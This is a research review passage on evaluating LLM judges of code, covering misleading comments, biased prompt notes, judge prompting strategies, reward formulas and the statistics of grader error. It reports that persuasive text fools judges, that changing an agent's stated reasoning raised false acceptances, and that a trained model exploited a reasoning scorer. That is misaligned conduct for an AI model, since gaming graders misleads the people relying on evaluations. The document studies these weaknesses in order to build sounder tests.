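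The small drop in J may still be real, because both kinds of comment lowered GPT-4o's J in all five languages, though a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with 200 programs of each kind. The misleading comments lowered J by up to 0.12, and the comment "correct code" lowered it by up to 0.07.

With misleading comments, GPT-4o rejected more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. Its specificity rose from 63.1% to 82.5%, so a test with only wrong programs would falsely suggest that the comments helped it find bugs.

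The other judges shifted in the same directions. In all 30 combinations of judge and language, "correct code" raised the acceptance of both correct and wrong programs. The effect on J depended on how strict the judge was to begin with, as the Python results show:

| Judge | Correct code accepted, no comment | J, no comment | J, "correct code" | J, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 0.478 | 0.432 | 0.430 |
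| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 0.432 | 0.399 | 0.453 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 0.449 | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 0.325 | 0.414 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.010 |

The comment "Correct code" lowered J for the two most lenient judges and raised it for the four stricter ones. A judge that rejects too much can benefit from a push toward acceptance, even one that contains no information. This doesn't make the comment a good addition to a prompt, since it also raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of wrong programs from 16.5% to 41.9%.

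The misleading comments harmed the stricter judges more. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 17.2% of correct programs with these comments, and J cannot exceed the share of correct programs accepted. The comments therefore changed more than these judges' readiness to accept programs.

Averaged over all judges and languages, the misleading comments shifted the rates by 15.3 percentage points, the label "correct code" by about 16, and the comment about a beginner by 5.6. Moon and colleagues also published examples of the judges' reasoning. In one, the judge used the false description from the comments to justify rejecting a correct program. In another, the judge reasoned soundly about a wrong program labeled "correct code" but accepted it anyway.

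Changes to the code itself can have a similar effect. When the researchers added eight unused functions to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, but rejected only 46.7% of wrong ones, down from 63.5%. This fits a known tendency of LLM judges to favor longer texts. The same judge also became more lenient when random letters replaced the variable names, but only if each name had at least two letters.

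All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may be less affected by such comments. An explanation like E gives a reason for each step, which could persuade a judge more than a two-word comment at the top of a file, or could help it notice that the code doesn't match the explanation. The study also had no condition with accurate comments, so part of the effect of the misleading ones may come from having any comments at all.

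### Descriptions of the answer

Text outside the submission can also influence a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to pick the better answer in pairs of correct and incorrect answers from CodeJudgeBench. They left the answers unchanged but added short notes about them to the prompt, such as one calling the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft.

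The researchers tested two small open-weight judges on each pair in both orders. The note always emphasized the first answer, which was correct in half of the trials. The table shows how often the judges picked the correct answer on the code-generation tasks.

| Judge | Note about the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
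| Qwen3-4B | a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The note changed which answer the judges preferred but had little effect on their average accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was hardly better than chance without a note, so a single sentence was enough to decide most of its verdicts. The results for Qwen3-4B are less reliable because it gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs.

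To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested a GPT model only with the correct answer first. On code generation, a note calling that answer a refined revision raised the model's accuracy from 80.0% to 89.2%. The same increase would occur if the model preferred whichever answer the note praised, so they treat such gains as signs of bias.

The effect isn't limited to short notes and comments. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning raised false acceptances.

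### Mistakes that have other causes

A judge can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of eight judges, the strongest of which was GPT-4-turbo.

In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug. In another 32%, it lacked information about other code that a working solution needed, and in 27%, the task description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was a made-up fault, where the judge criticized statements that weren't in the program or reported features as missing when they were there. Some judges also rejected working code for being inefficient, and in a few cases the judge correctly rejected code that had passed only because the tests were too weak.

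Hiding the explanation would not prevent most of these mistakes. Giving the judge more of the surrounding code might help with some, but GPT-4-turbo did no better on functions that depended only on the standard library.

Who wrote the code may matter too. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written reference solutions in Java, all of which pass the tests, compared with 28% of all correct Java programs. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Alternatively, the models may have written passing programs mainly for easier problems, where judging is also easier. Either way, a test set shouldn't combine human-written correct programs with model-written wrong ones.

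### Hiding the explanation

The simplest way to stop an explanation from influencing the code verdict is to withhold it from the judge. E+C and E′+C become the same input, as do E+C′ and E′+C′, so any remaining difference between verdicts within a pair is random variation. If the benchmark also grades the explanation, a separate call to the judge can assess it.

Withholding the text also removes any help it gave the judge. The judges that Jiang and colleagues tested lost only about two percentage points of accuracy without the text, but they were assessing ordinary submissions. When the explanation and code disagree, the text is more likely to mislead the judge, so hiding it may well improve accuracy.

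The program can still contain persuasive text after the explanation is removed. Removing comments would undo four of the six alterations that Moon and colleagues tested, but not the random variable names or the unused functions. In Python, a description at the start of a function is a string, not a comment, so deleting only comments leaves it in. Variable names and printed messages can also contain claims about the code. A tool that removes such text must not change what the program does, and running the tests before and after is a quick check.

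Hiding the explanation doesn't help a judge that misreads the code, so the control with no explanation shows roughly how much hiding it could help.

### Asking for test cases and running the code

A judge that has to work through specific inputs may pay more attention to what a program does. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. The model first wrote at least three test cases from the problem description. It then received them with the code and reasoned through whether the program would pass, without the program being run.

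| Comments in the code | J, usual prompt | J, test cases first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0.335* |
| "Correct code" | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Misleading comments | 0.453 | 0.337 |

\* Calculated from rounded rates.

The judge became less sensitive to misleading comments, which lowered its acceptance of correct programs by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 10.8 under the usual prompt. But it also became worse at the task. Without comments, it accepted 63.8% of correct programs, down from 79.7%. Even with misleading comments, the usual prompt gave a higher J. Reduced sensitivity to comments is therefore not enough to show that a repair works, because a judge that rejected every program would not be affected by comments at all.

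One likely weakness is that a model can make mistakes when it traces a program without running it. Running the program removes this source of error, but someone still has to determine the right answer for each input. Suppose a judge tests C′ on the list [1, 3, 3, 5] with x = 3, and C′ returns 3. The judge will mark this wrong only if it has determined that the problem requires 1. If it takes the expected answer from explanation E′, it will get 3 and accept the program.

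The judge should therefore write the test cases from the problem statement before it sees the submission, as in Moon and colleagues' experiment. The expected answers also need checking, for example against a brute-force solution, or the judge may reject correct programs because of its own mistakes.

### Asking for reasons and corrections

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether asking a judge to justify its verdict makes it more careful. They used more than 700 Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of algorithms with known bugs. They prompted each of five judges in three ways, asking for a verdict alone, for a verdict and an explanation, and for both plus a corrected program if the verdict was "no".

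On every benchmark, every judge rejected a larger share of correct programs with the most detailed prompt than with the verdict-only prompt. False acceptances mostly fell, but not enough to compensate, and J was lower in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 451 with the most detailed one, though it had accepted only 19 incorrect programs with the verdict-only prompt.

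In the most detailed prompt, the judge gives its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons can't inform the verdict. A "yes" also finishes the task, while a "no" requires an explanation and a correction. The request for a correction may suggest that there is something to correct. These results therefore don't show that a judge gets worse when it reasons before deciding.

Asking for reasons has made less difference to other judges. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the test results, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17 with a rationale and 0.16 without one for Java, and 0.07 and 0.05 for Python.

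The judges' explanations in Jin and Chen's experiment suggest why they rejected correct programs. In 48.2% of 4,190 such explanations, the judge claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14.1%, the judge relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 13.2% it claimed a boundary error, such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" was supposedly needed. A judge that made this last mistake about program C would recommend changing it to C′.

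A judge can correctly reject a program for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o rejected a buggy program, it identified the right type of bug in only 58–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also compared the explanations with the known bugs. Testers who need useful feedback as well as correct verdicts can check the judge's stated reason against the failing input stored for each case.

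### Running the judge's proposed correction

Jin and Chen also built a filter that uses the judge's corrections to catch its false rejections. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o generates. It then settles the verdict as follows:

| Original program | Proposed correction | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
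| passes | passes, with the same outputs | accept |
| passes | fails | accept |
| fails | passes | reject |
| fails | fails | use only the benchmark's tests and let the judge try again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

The filter's reliability depends on its tests. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects C and proposes C′ as the correction. C passes a test that searches for 3 in [1, 3, 3, 5] and C′ fails it, so the filter accepts C. Now suppose the judge rightly rejects C′ and proposes C, but the tests search only for absent values. Both programs pass with the same outputs, so the filter wrongly accepts C′.

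In the experiment, the filter reduced the average rate of false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any judge. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they fell slightly on two benchmarks. The filter only changes rejections into acceptances, so it can't have caused this fall, and the judge's verdicts must also have varied between runs.

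These gains are less impressive than they look because the correct programs are the benchmarks' own reference solutions. Those should pass the benchmarks' tests, so running the tests alone would have accepted nearly all of them. The experiment shows that tests can correct an overly strict judge, but not that the judge adds anything to the tests.

The baseline was the most detailed prompt, which had itself made the judges stricter. With the filter, GPT-4o reached a J of 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.60 on MBPP, compared with 0.71 and 0.60 when asked only for a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained much more on HumanEval, reaching 0.88 with the filter compared with 0.71 for the simplest prompt.

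### Retesting in both directions

A repair that makes a judge stricter usually reduces false acceptances, and one that makes it more lenient usually reduces false rejections. A drop in either rate alone therefore does not show that the judge has become better at telling correct code from wrong code. The table gives both rates before and after four of the changes described above. The GPT-4o results are for HumanEval.

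| Change | Judge | Correct code accepted | Wrong code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases first, not run | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 63.8% | 63.5% → 69.7% | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| Explanation requested | GPT-4o | 73.8% → 41.5% | 97.6% → 100% | 0.71 → 0.42 |
| Explanation and correction requested | GPT-4o | 73.8% → 26.8% | 97.6% → 100% | 0.71 → 0.27 |
| Filter added to the correction prompt | GPT-4o | 29.3% → 76.8% | 100% → 98.2% | 0.29 → 0.75 |

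The results on correct programs reverse the conclusions about all four changes. On wrong programs alone, the first three look like improvements and the filter looks slightly harmful. GPT-4o's two sets of results with the correction prompt also differ slightly (26.8% and 29.3%), so the comparison should use a fresh baseline run.

In an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested judges only on correct programs and proposed two prompts to make them less critical. One tells the judge to list the task's requirements and then check each one. The other tells it to describe the required behavior and the code's actual behavior, then compare them.

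On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct programs with the simple prompt, 72.0% with the checklist and 85.4% with the comparison. The test included no wrong programs, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o judged better or just accepted more programs. On MBPP, however, the checklist lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 63.7% to 48.3%.

Mismatched cases can show both whether a repair reduces the influence of the text and whether it improves the verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts the four binary-search submissions, and many sets like them, at these invented rates:

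| | E+C | E′+C | E+C′ | E′+C′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 92% | 70% | 48% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Explanation hidden | 84% | 84% | 35% | 35% | 0.49 |
| Corrections requested | 50% | 42% | 10% | 6% | 0.38 |

Here J is the average acceptance rate for correct code minus the average for wrong code. Hiding the explanation and requesting corrections both reduce the explanation's effect, which originally changed acceptance by 22 percentage points. But only hiding the explanation improves J, because requesting corrections makes the judge reject more than half of the correct programs.

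The two versions of the judge should assess the same submissions, including the matched controls, so that differences between cases don't affect the comparison. Comparing individual verdicts is also useful, because a repair can fix 20 mistakes and introduce 20 others without changing either rate. If the tester tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest J, that prompt needs another test on new cases, since part of its lead is likely to be luck.

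## Graders that must judge the explanation itself

Hiding the explanation keeps it from biasing the grader's verdict on the code, but the grader has to read it when the scoring rule requires a sound explanation. The grader must then reject E′+C because of a few words in the text, even though the program works and passes every test.

Three tasks are easy to confuse here: deciding whether the explanation is sound, deciding whether the code follows it, and rejecting a submission because of its actual fault. For the binary-search submissions, the right answers are:

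| Question | E+C | E′+C′ | E+C′ | E′+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation sound? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Does the code follow it? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Where is the fault? | nowhere | in both parts | in the code | in the explanation |

A bare "reject" could apply to any of the last three columns. The two yes/no answers tell these four submissions apart, but a submission with a faulty explanation and code that is wrong in some other way can also get two answers of "no". The grader still needs tests to check the code.

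### Choosing the sounder explanation

*ReCode* includes LiveCodeBench-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging the soundness of reasoning. Each of its 219 items pairs a sound reasoning passage with a flawed one for the same coding problem, and the judge has to pick the better one. Random guessing would score 50% on average. *ReCode* also tests the models on the code part of RewardBench, an older benchmark that asks which of two programs is correct.

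| Model | Picks the better reasoning | Picks the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7% | 98.1% |
| ReCode's own 7-billion-parameter model | 62.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.7% | 77.6% |

With 219 pairs, each figure in the middle column has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between the columns is too large to be chance, but part of it may be because the models saw the older benchmark's problems in training. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

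To build the pairs, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions with reasoning for each problem. GPT-4o then labeled a solution "yes" if the reasoning was flawed and the code followed it, "no" if the reasoning was sound and the code followed it, and "none" if the code did something else. E+C therefore gets "no", E′+C′ gets "yes", and both mismatched cases get "none". The researchers discarded the solutions labeled "none" and checked the rest by hand.

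This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves cases where the explanation and code disagree untested. A judge that can identify the better of two explanations may still miss a faulty explanation when the code works.

A larger sample from the same study shows how much depends on the definition of a flaw. GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning behind 33,146 programs that, in its view, followed their reasoning:

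| | Code passes | Code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 |
| Reasoning judged flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 |

It found flaws in 62% of the reasoning behind passing programs and 66% of the reasoning behind failing ones. The difference is tiny, but statistically significant because the sample is so large.

The 5,051 passing programs with flawed reasoning are also puzzling, because if correct code follows its reasoning, the method must be sound. Either the tests missed thousands of wrong programs, or the code often departed from the reasoning, or GPT-4o-mini counted flaws that wouldn't cause a programmer to write wrong code. The last probably explains many of the cases, because the study also treats redundant steps and missing links as flaws. A grader for E′+C needs a narrower instruction, such as to count a fault only if it would lead a competent programmer to write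 a program that fails.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code passes

ReCode uses its reasoning scores to train a model to write code. The reward for each submission is

R = R_format + R_outcome + I(R_outcome = 1) × R_reasoning

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout, R_outcome is 1 if the program passes every test, and R_reasoning is a score from 0 to 1 for the explanation. I(R_outcome = 1) is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, so the explanation's score counts only when the program passes.

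Suppose the layout is right and the reasoning score is 0.9 for E and 0.2 for E′. The table compares this formula with two alternatives the researchers tried. One adds the three terms. The other multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. That share is 4/5 for C′ if the tests search [1, 3, 3, 5] for 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

| Submission | Simple sum | Weighted by tests passed | ReCode |
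|---|---|---|---|
| E+C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| E′+C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| E+C′ | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.0 |
| E′+C′ | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.0 |

With the simple sum, a wrong program with a good enough explanation earns almost as much as E′+C. In training with this formula, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving, so the model had learned to exploit the scorer. The weighted version also produced worse programs than ReCode's formula.

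ReCode's formula protects the reward from persuasive text only to the extent that the tests catch faulty code. If the suite searched only for absent values, C′ would pass and E+C′ would earn 2.9. The formula also doesn't enforce the rule that both parts must be right, since E′+C still earns more than twice as much as any submission with failing code. A benchmark with that rule would also need a minimum reasoning score.

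### Judging one explanation at a time

A benchmark grader usually has to judge a single explanation rather than choose between two. CodeRQ-Bench, which Li and colleagues built to test this, has 732 reasoning passages from four sources:

| Source | Task | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | write a function | 70 | 160 |
| SWE-bench | add a feature to a project | 21 | 90 |
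| ClassEval | summarize a piece of code | 112 | 27 |
| DebugBench | decide whether a program has a bug | 153 | 99 |

The CoderEval and SWE-bench passages are the ones from DeepSeek-R1 among the 1,023 pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected. Fourteen of the sound passages come with failing code, but none of the faulty passages come with passing code. The code-writing half of CodeRQ-Bench therefore has no cases like E′+C. A grader that ignored the reasoning and just ran the tests would have 85% sensitivity and 100% specificity on this half.

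Li and colleagues first tried three existing evaluators, all designed for general reasoning:

- ReCEval checks whether each step follows from the others, using a small model trained on ordinary language.
- SocREval has GPT-4 write its own answer before it scores the reasoning.
- CaSE scores each step using only the text that comes before it.

The researchers treated scores at or above the midpoint as acceptance and counted 1,069 misjudgments, made up of the 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms above. If each evaluator scored all 732 passages, their combined sensitivity was 66% and their specificity 37%, which gives a J of 0.03. The midpoint may be a poor cutoff for some evaluators, but the evaluators' rankings of the passages were also often close to random.

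GPT-5.2 diagnosed the misjudgments and sorted them into five overlapping categories. The researchers checked 65 of the diagnoses and considered 61 valid.

| Limitation | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check technical claims | accepts faulty reasoning (85%) | A plan resets Python's logging system with a command that the documentation reserves for program exit. |
| Ignores ambiguity in the task | accepts faulty reasoning (77%) | The task says to set some options without naming them, and the plan invents them. |
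| Combines step scores badly | rejects sound reasoning (75%) | Two section headings get zeros, so a sound passage scores 1 out of 3. |
| Compares the reasoning with its own answer | accepts faulty reasoning (97%) | The plan and the evaluator both assume that "silenced" arguments are those set to `False`. |
| Misunderstands code | rejects sound reasoning (91%) | A correct plan for splitting a version number at its dots scores 0.21 out of 1. |

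Comparing the explanation with the grader's own answer is especially risky for cases like E′+C, because a grader that makes the same boundary mistake as E′ will approve the explanation. The ambiguity cases are less convincing as examples of grader mistakes. If the task doesn't say which options to set, two careful people could disagree about whether the plan is faulty.

### What the proposed evaluator adds

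Li and colleagues designed the evaluator VERA to address these limitations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the reasoning from 1 to 10 and can search the web to check technical claims. VERA converts this score r to p = (r − 1)/9. The model then estimates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4, VERA adds a × min(2h − 1, 0) to p, which can lower the score but not raise it. The final score can't go below 0.

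For the plan that invents options, the model gave r = 6, a = 0.5 and h = 0.2. These values make p about 0.56 and the correction −0.30, for a final score of about 0.26. The published example gives 0.47, which doesn't match the formula, although both scores are below the midpoint.

The next table shows the probability that a randomly chosen sound passage scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

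| Source | Best earlier evaluator | VERA | VERA without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SWE-bench | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ClassEval | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| DebugBench | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, doubling this figure and subtracting 1 gives J. VERA's results would correspond to a J of 0.28 to 0.44, so even the best evaluator in the study is far from reliable. The SWE-bench result is very uncertain because it depends on only 21 sound passages.

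The improvement over earlier evaluators may be smaller on new data. The researchers designed VERA after studying mistakes on these same passages, and they chose the ambiguity cutoff of 0.4 by comparing results on them. Web search might also have helped by finding the original solutions, since the CoderEval and SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects.

VERA's instructions tell the grader to judge both whether the reasoning is correct and whether it leads to an output that solves the problem, so the working program in E′+C could raise the score of its faulty explanation. Grading the explanation in a separate call, without the code, would avoid this.

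### Detecting a disagreement and locating it

*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders can detect disagreements between code and its explanation in scientific software. Its dataset, Solver2System, starts from 32 Python programs that simulate heat, waves or fluids. Each program comes with its equations, a description in words and its numerical output.

The researchers either left these four views alone or corrupted exactly one. For example, they flipped a sign or added a false term in the code, which still ran. Eight open-weight models then had to decide whether the views agreed and, if not, which one was wrong.

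| Change | Disagreement reported |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Code corrupted | 63% |
| Numerical output shuffled | 75% |
| Numerical output taken from the corrupted program | 88% |

The models flagged 63% of the items with corrupted code, but they also flagged 47% of the items where nothing was wrong, so their J on corrupted code was only 0.16. Some of the false alarms may be understandable, because the output covered only ten points in time and had no units, but a grader with this error rate would reject nearly half of all consistent submissions.

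Locating the fault was even harder. When the code was corrupted, the models blamed the numerical output for 21% of items and sometimes blamed the equations or the description, so they correctly blamed the code for at most about 40% of items. Newer Qwen models were better at locating a disagreement once they had reported one, but they raised false alarms about as often as older ones.

With comments removed in both conditions, replacing informative variable names with meaningless ones lowered the rate of correct identification by 4 percentage points overall, and by 6.4 points when the error was in the equations, even though the code did the same thing. The same control would be useful for E′+C, since a variable name can influence how a judge reads the explanation.

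Solver2System can identify a wrong view when the other three agree. An ordinary submission has only two views, the explanation and the program. E+C′ and E′+C contain the same disagreement about elements equal to x, so the grader has to use the problem statement to decide which part is wrong.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In another experiment, Berman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judge whether a program simulated the physics correctly. The models could run the program and analyze its output before giving a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the reasons they gave for each correct rejection with the original and corrupted code. The table gives the results with the most thinking allowed.

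| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted programs rejected | 120 of 128 (94%) | 124 of 128 (97%) |
| Rejections that identify a real fault | 69% | 100% |
| Rejections with a false claim about the code | 21% | 3% |
| Corrupted programs rejected with a real fault identified | about 65% | 97% |

The two models seem almost equally good at catching faulty programs when only their verdicts are compared, but the gap exceeds 30 percentage points when their reasons are checked. A physics expert reviewed 20 of the justifications and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19 cases about whether they identified a real fault. But the expert found fewer false claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so the 21% figure may be too high.

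In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, detected that a program produced invalid numbers but attributed them to a correct formula for the speed of a shock wave. The bug was a subtraction in the wrong order elsewhere in the code. A user who followed this diagnosis would have changed a correct line and left the bug in place.

A model can also reject faulty programs because it rejects most programs, correct or not. With thinking off and misleading comments in the code, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 25% of the correct programs, even when it could run them, so its rejections in that setting are weak evidence that it had found a fault.

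The bug-detection part of CodeRQ-Bench probably has the same problem. GPT-4o's reasoning was sound in 153 of 252 cases (61%). Li and colleagues don't report how often its verdicts were right, but the results of near-random evaluators suggest about 84%. If so, at least a fifth of the cases have a correct verdict but faulty reasoning.

A justification that fits the verdict doesn't solve this problem, because both can be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLM judges, includes a test in which people read judges' justifications and inferred the verdicts. When the judge was wrong, people inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the justifications and the correct one from 2%.

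*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares judges' reasons with those that people gave for the same choices. Judges with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well their reasons matched the human ones. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on this than a model with similar accuracy. These tests didn't focus on code, but they give another reason to check what a judge found as well as its verdict.

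### Asking for the location of the fault

With seeded faults, the tester already knows what is wrong and can compare the judge's reason with it. All of the following invented reasons support a correct rejection of E′+C when both parts must be right:

| Judge's reason | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| "The explanation moves right when the middle element equals x, which can skip the first match." | the actual fault |
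| "The explanation and the program treat equal elements differently." | a disagreement, but not which part is wrong |
| "The program returns 3 when x = 3." | a fault that the program doesn't have |
| "The explanation doesn't mention the empty list." | a harmless omission |

Only the first reason shows that the judge found the fault. Scoring only the verdict would count all four as equally good, and a set of such cases would overstate how well the judge assesses explanations.

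The request should be specific enough that the judge's answers can be checked. The judge can give separate verdicts on the explanation and the code, quote the first false statement, and provide an input for which following the explanation would give a wrong answer. It should also be allowed to answer "no fault", because a judge that must name a fault may invent one.

For E′+C, the tester can easily check the judge's input by running C′, which does what E′ describes, and comparing the result with the correct answer. In the list [1, 3, 3, 5], searching for 3 confirms the fault, but searching for 4 doesn't. For other faulty explanations, the tester needs a program written directly from the text.

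Asking only for a quotation is less informative, because a judge that rejects a four-sentence explanation and picks a sentence at random will find the altered one a quarter of the time. Making the same request for E+C is also important, because judges in Jin and Chen's experiments rejected more correct programs when asked for explanations and corrections. If the judge quotes the corresponding sentence from E as a fault, its success on E′ may not be due to the change.

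Testers should separately report the share of faulty explanations that the judge rejects and the share it rejects for the right reason. The second figure is the better guide to whether the judge can find faults in new explanations. To calculate it, testers need to check some of the judge's reasons by hand, because the judge may describe the seeded fault in unexpected words or find a real fault that the tester missed.

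## Estimating sensitivity and specificity from the cases

Once every case has a label, a tester can estimate a grader's error rates by counting its verdicts. The main choice is which cases to count together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester builds the four kinds of submission from each of 100 problems and a judge accepts these numbers:

| | Correct code | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound explanation** | 94 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
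| **Faulty explanation** | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Under the code-only rule, the judge's sensitivity is 0.94 with a sound explanation and 0.60 with a faulty one. Its specificity is 0.70 with a sound explanation and 0.92 with a faulty one. Pooled across explanations, sensitivity is 154/200 = 0.77 and specificity is 162/200 = 0.81. The pooled figures suggest that the judge makes both kinds of mistake about equally often, but they don't show how heavily its mistakes depend on the explanation.

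With the code held fixed, replacing a faulty explanation with a sound one raises acceptance by 34 percentage points for correct programs and 22 for wrong ones. Both differences should be zero if the judge grades only the code. The judge also responds to the code. Acceptance is 64 points lower for wrong programs than for correct ones when the explanation is sound, and 52 points lower when it is faulty.

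If both parts must be right, the grader should accept only submissions like E+C. Sensitivity is still 0.94, but specificity now has three values: 0.70 when the explanation is sound but the code is wrong, 0.40 when the explanation is faulty but the code is correct, and 0.92 when both are wrong.

The three values average to a specificity of 0.67, but that figure depends on the groups being the same size. Of the 1,023 real pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, 838 should be rejected under this rule, and 757 of those are wrong in both parts. With that mix, the same judge would have a specificity of 0.89, so reporting the three values separately is better.

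### What J measures and what it leaves out

J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, combines the two rates in one number. For the invented judge under the code-only rule, it depends on which cases the tester includes:

| Cases included | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right or both wrong | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Mismatched cases | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All four groups | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

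The case for using J comes from Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*. If a share x of a model's submissions deserves acceptance, the grader accepts a share of

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

When x rises, the accepted share rises J times as much. With a J of 0.58, one model's true lead of ten points over another would appear as a lead of about six, if the grader's error rates are the same for both.

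Unlike accuracy, J doesn't depend on the mix of labels. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses. The other catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, because most responses are acceptable, but the first has a higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

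However, J still depends on the mix of cases within each label, as the table shows. It also doesn't indicate which mistake is more common. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60 has the same J as the invented judge, but it would be a worse choice for screening code that nobody else will check. J weights the two rates equally, which makes it better suited to comparing models than to this kind of screening.

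The same judge can have a different J for each model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to mark biology answers from two small models. J was 0.38 for the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B, a difference too large to be chance. Fiedler recommends treating a low J as a warning, but not taking a high J as proof that the results are reliable. For mismatched cases, this means starting from submissions by several models and checking whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

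### How uncertain the rates are

The judge accepted 30 of the 100 wrong programs with sound explanations, but another 100 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share r is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

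(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For r = 0.30 and n = 100, the interval is about 0.22 to 0.40, so the interval for this group's specificity is about 0.60 to 0.78. For the 60 acceptances of correct code with a faulty explanation, the interval is 0.50 to 0.69, which doesn't overlap the interval of 0.88 to 0.97 for correct code with a sound explanation.

The more familiar interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), uses the observed share r in the standard error. It works well enough for 30 out of 100 but fails when r is near 0 or 1. If a grader makes no mistakes on 20 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the grader never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the familiar interval on simulated evaluations of 100 questions and found that the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of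 the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

J needs an interval too. With 200 correct and 200 wrong programs, the pooled J of 0.58 has a margin of about ±0.08. That margin assumes the cases are independent, but the four versions of one problem may be correlated.

### How many cases a limit requires

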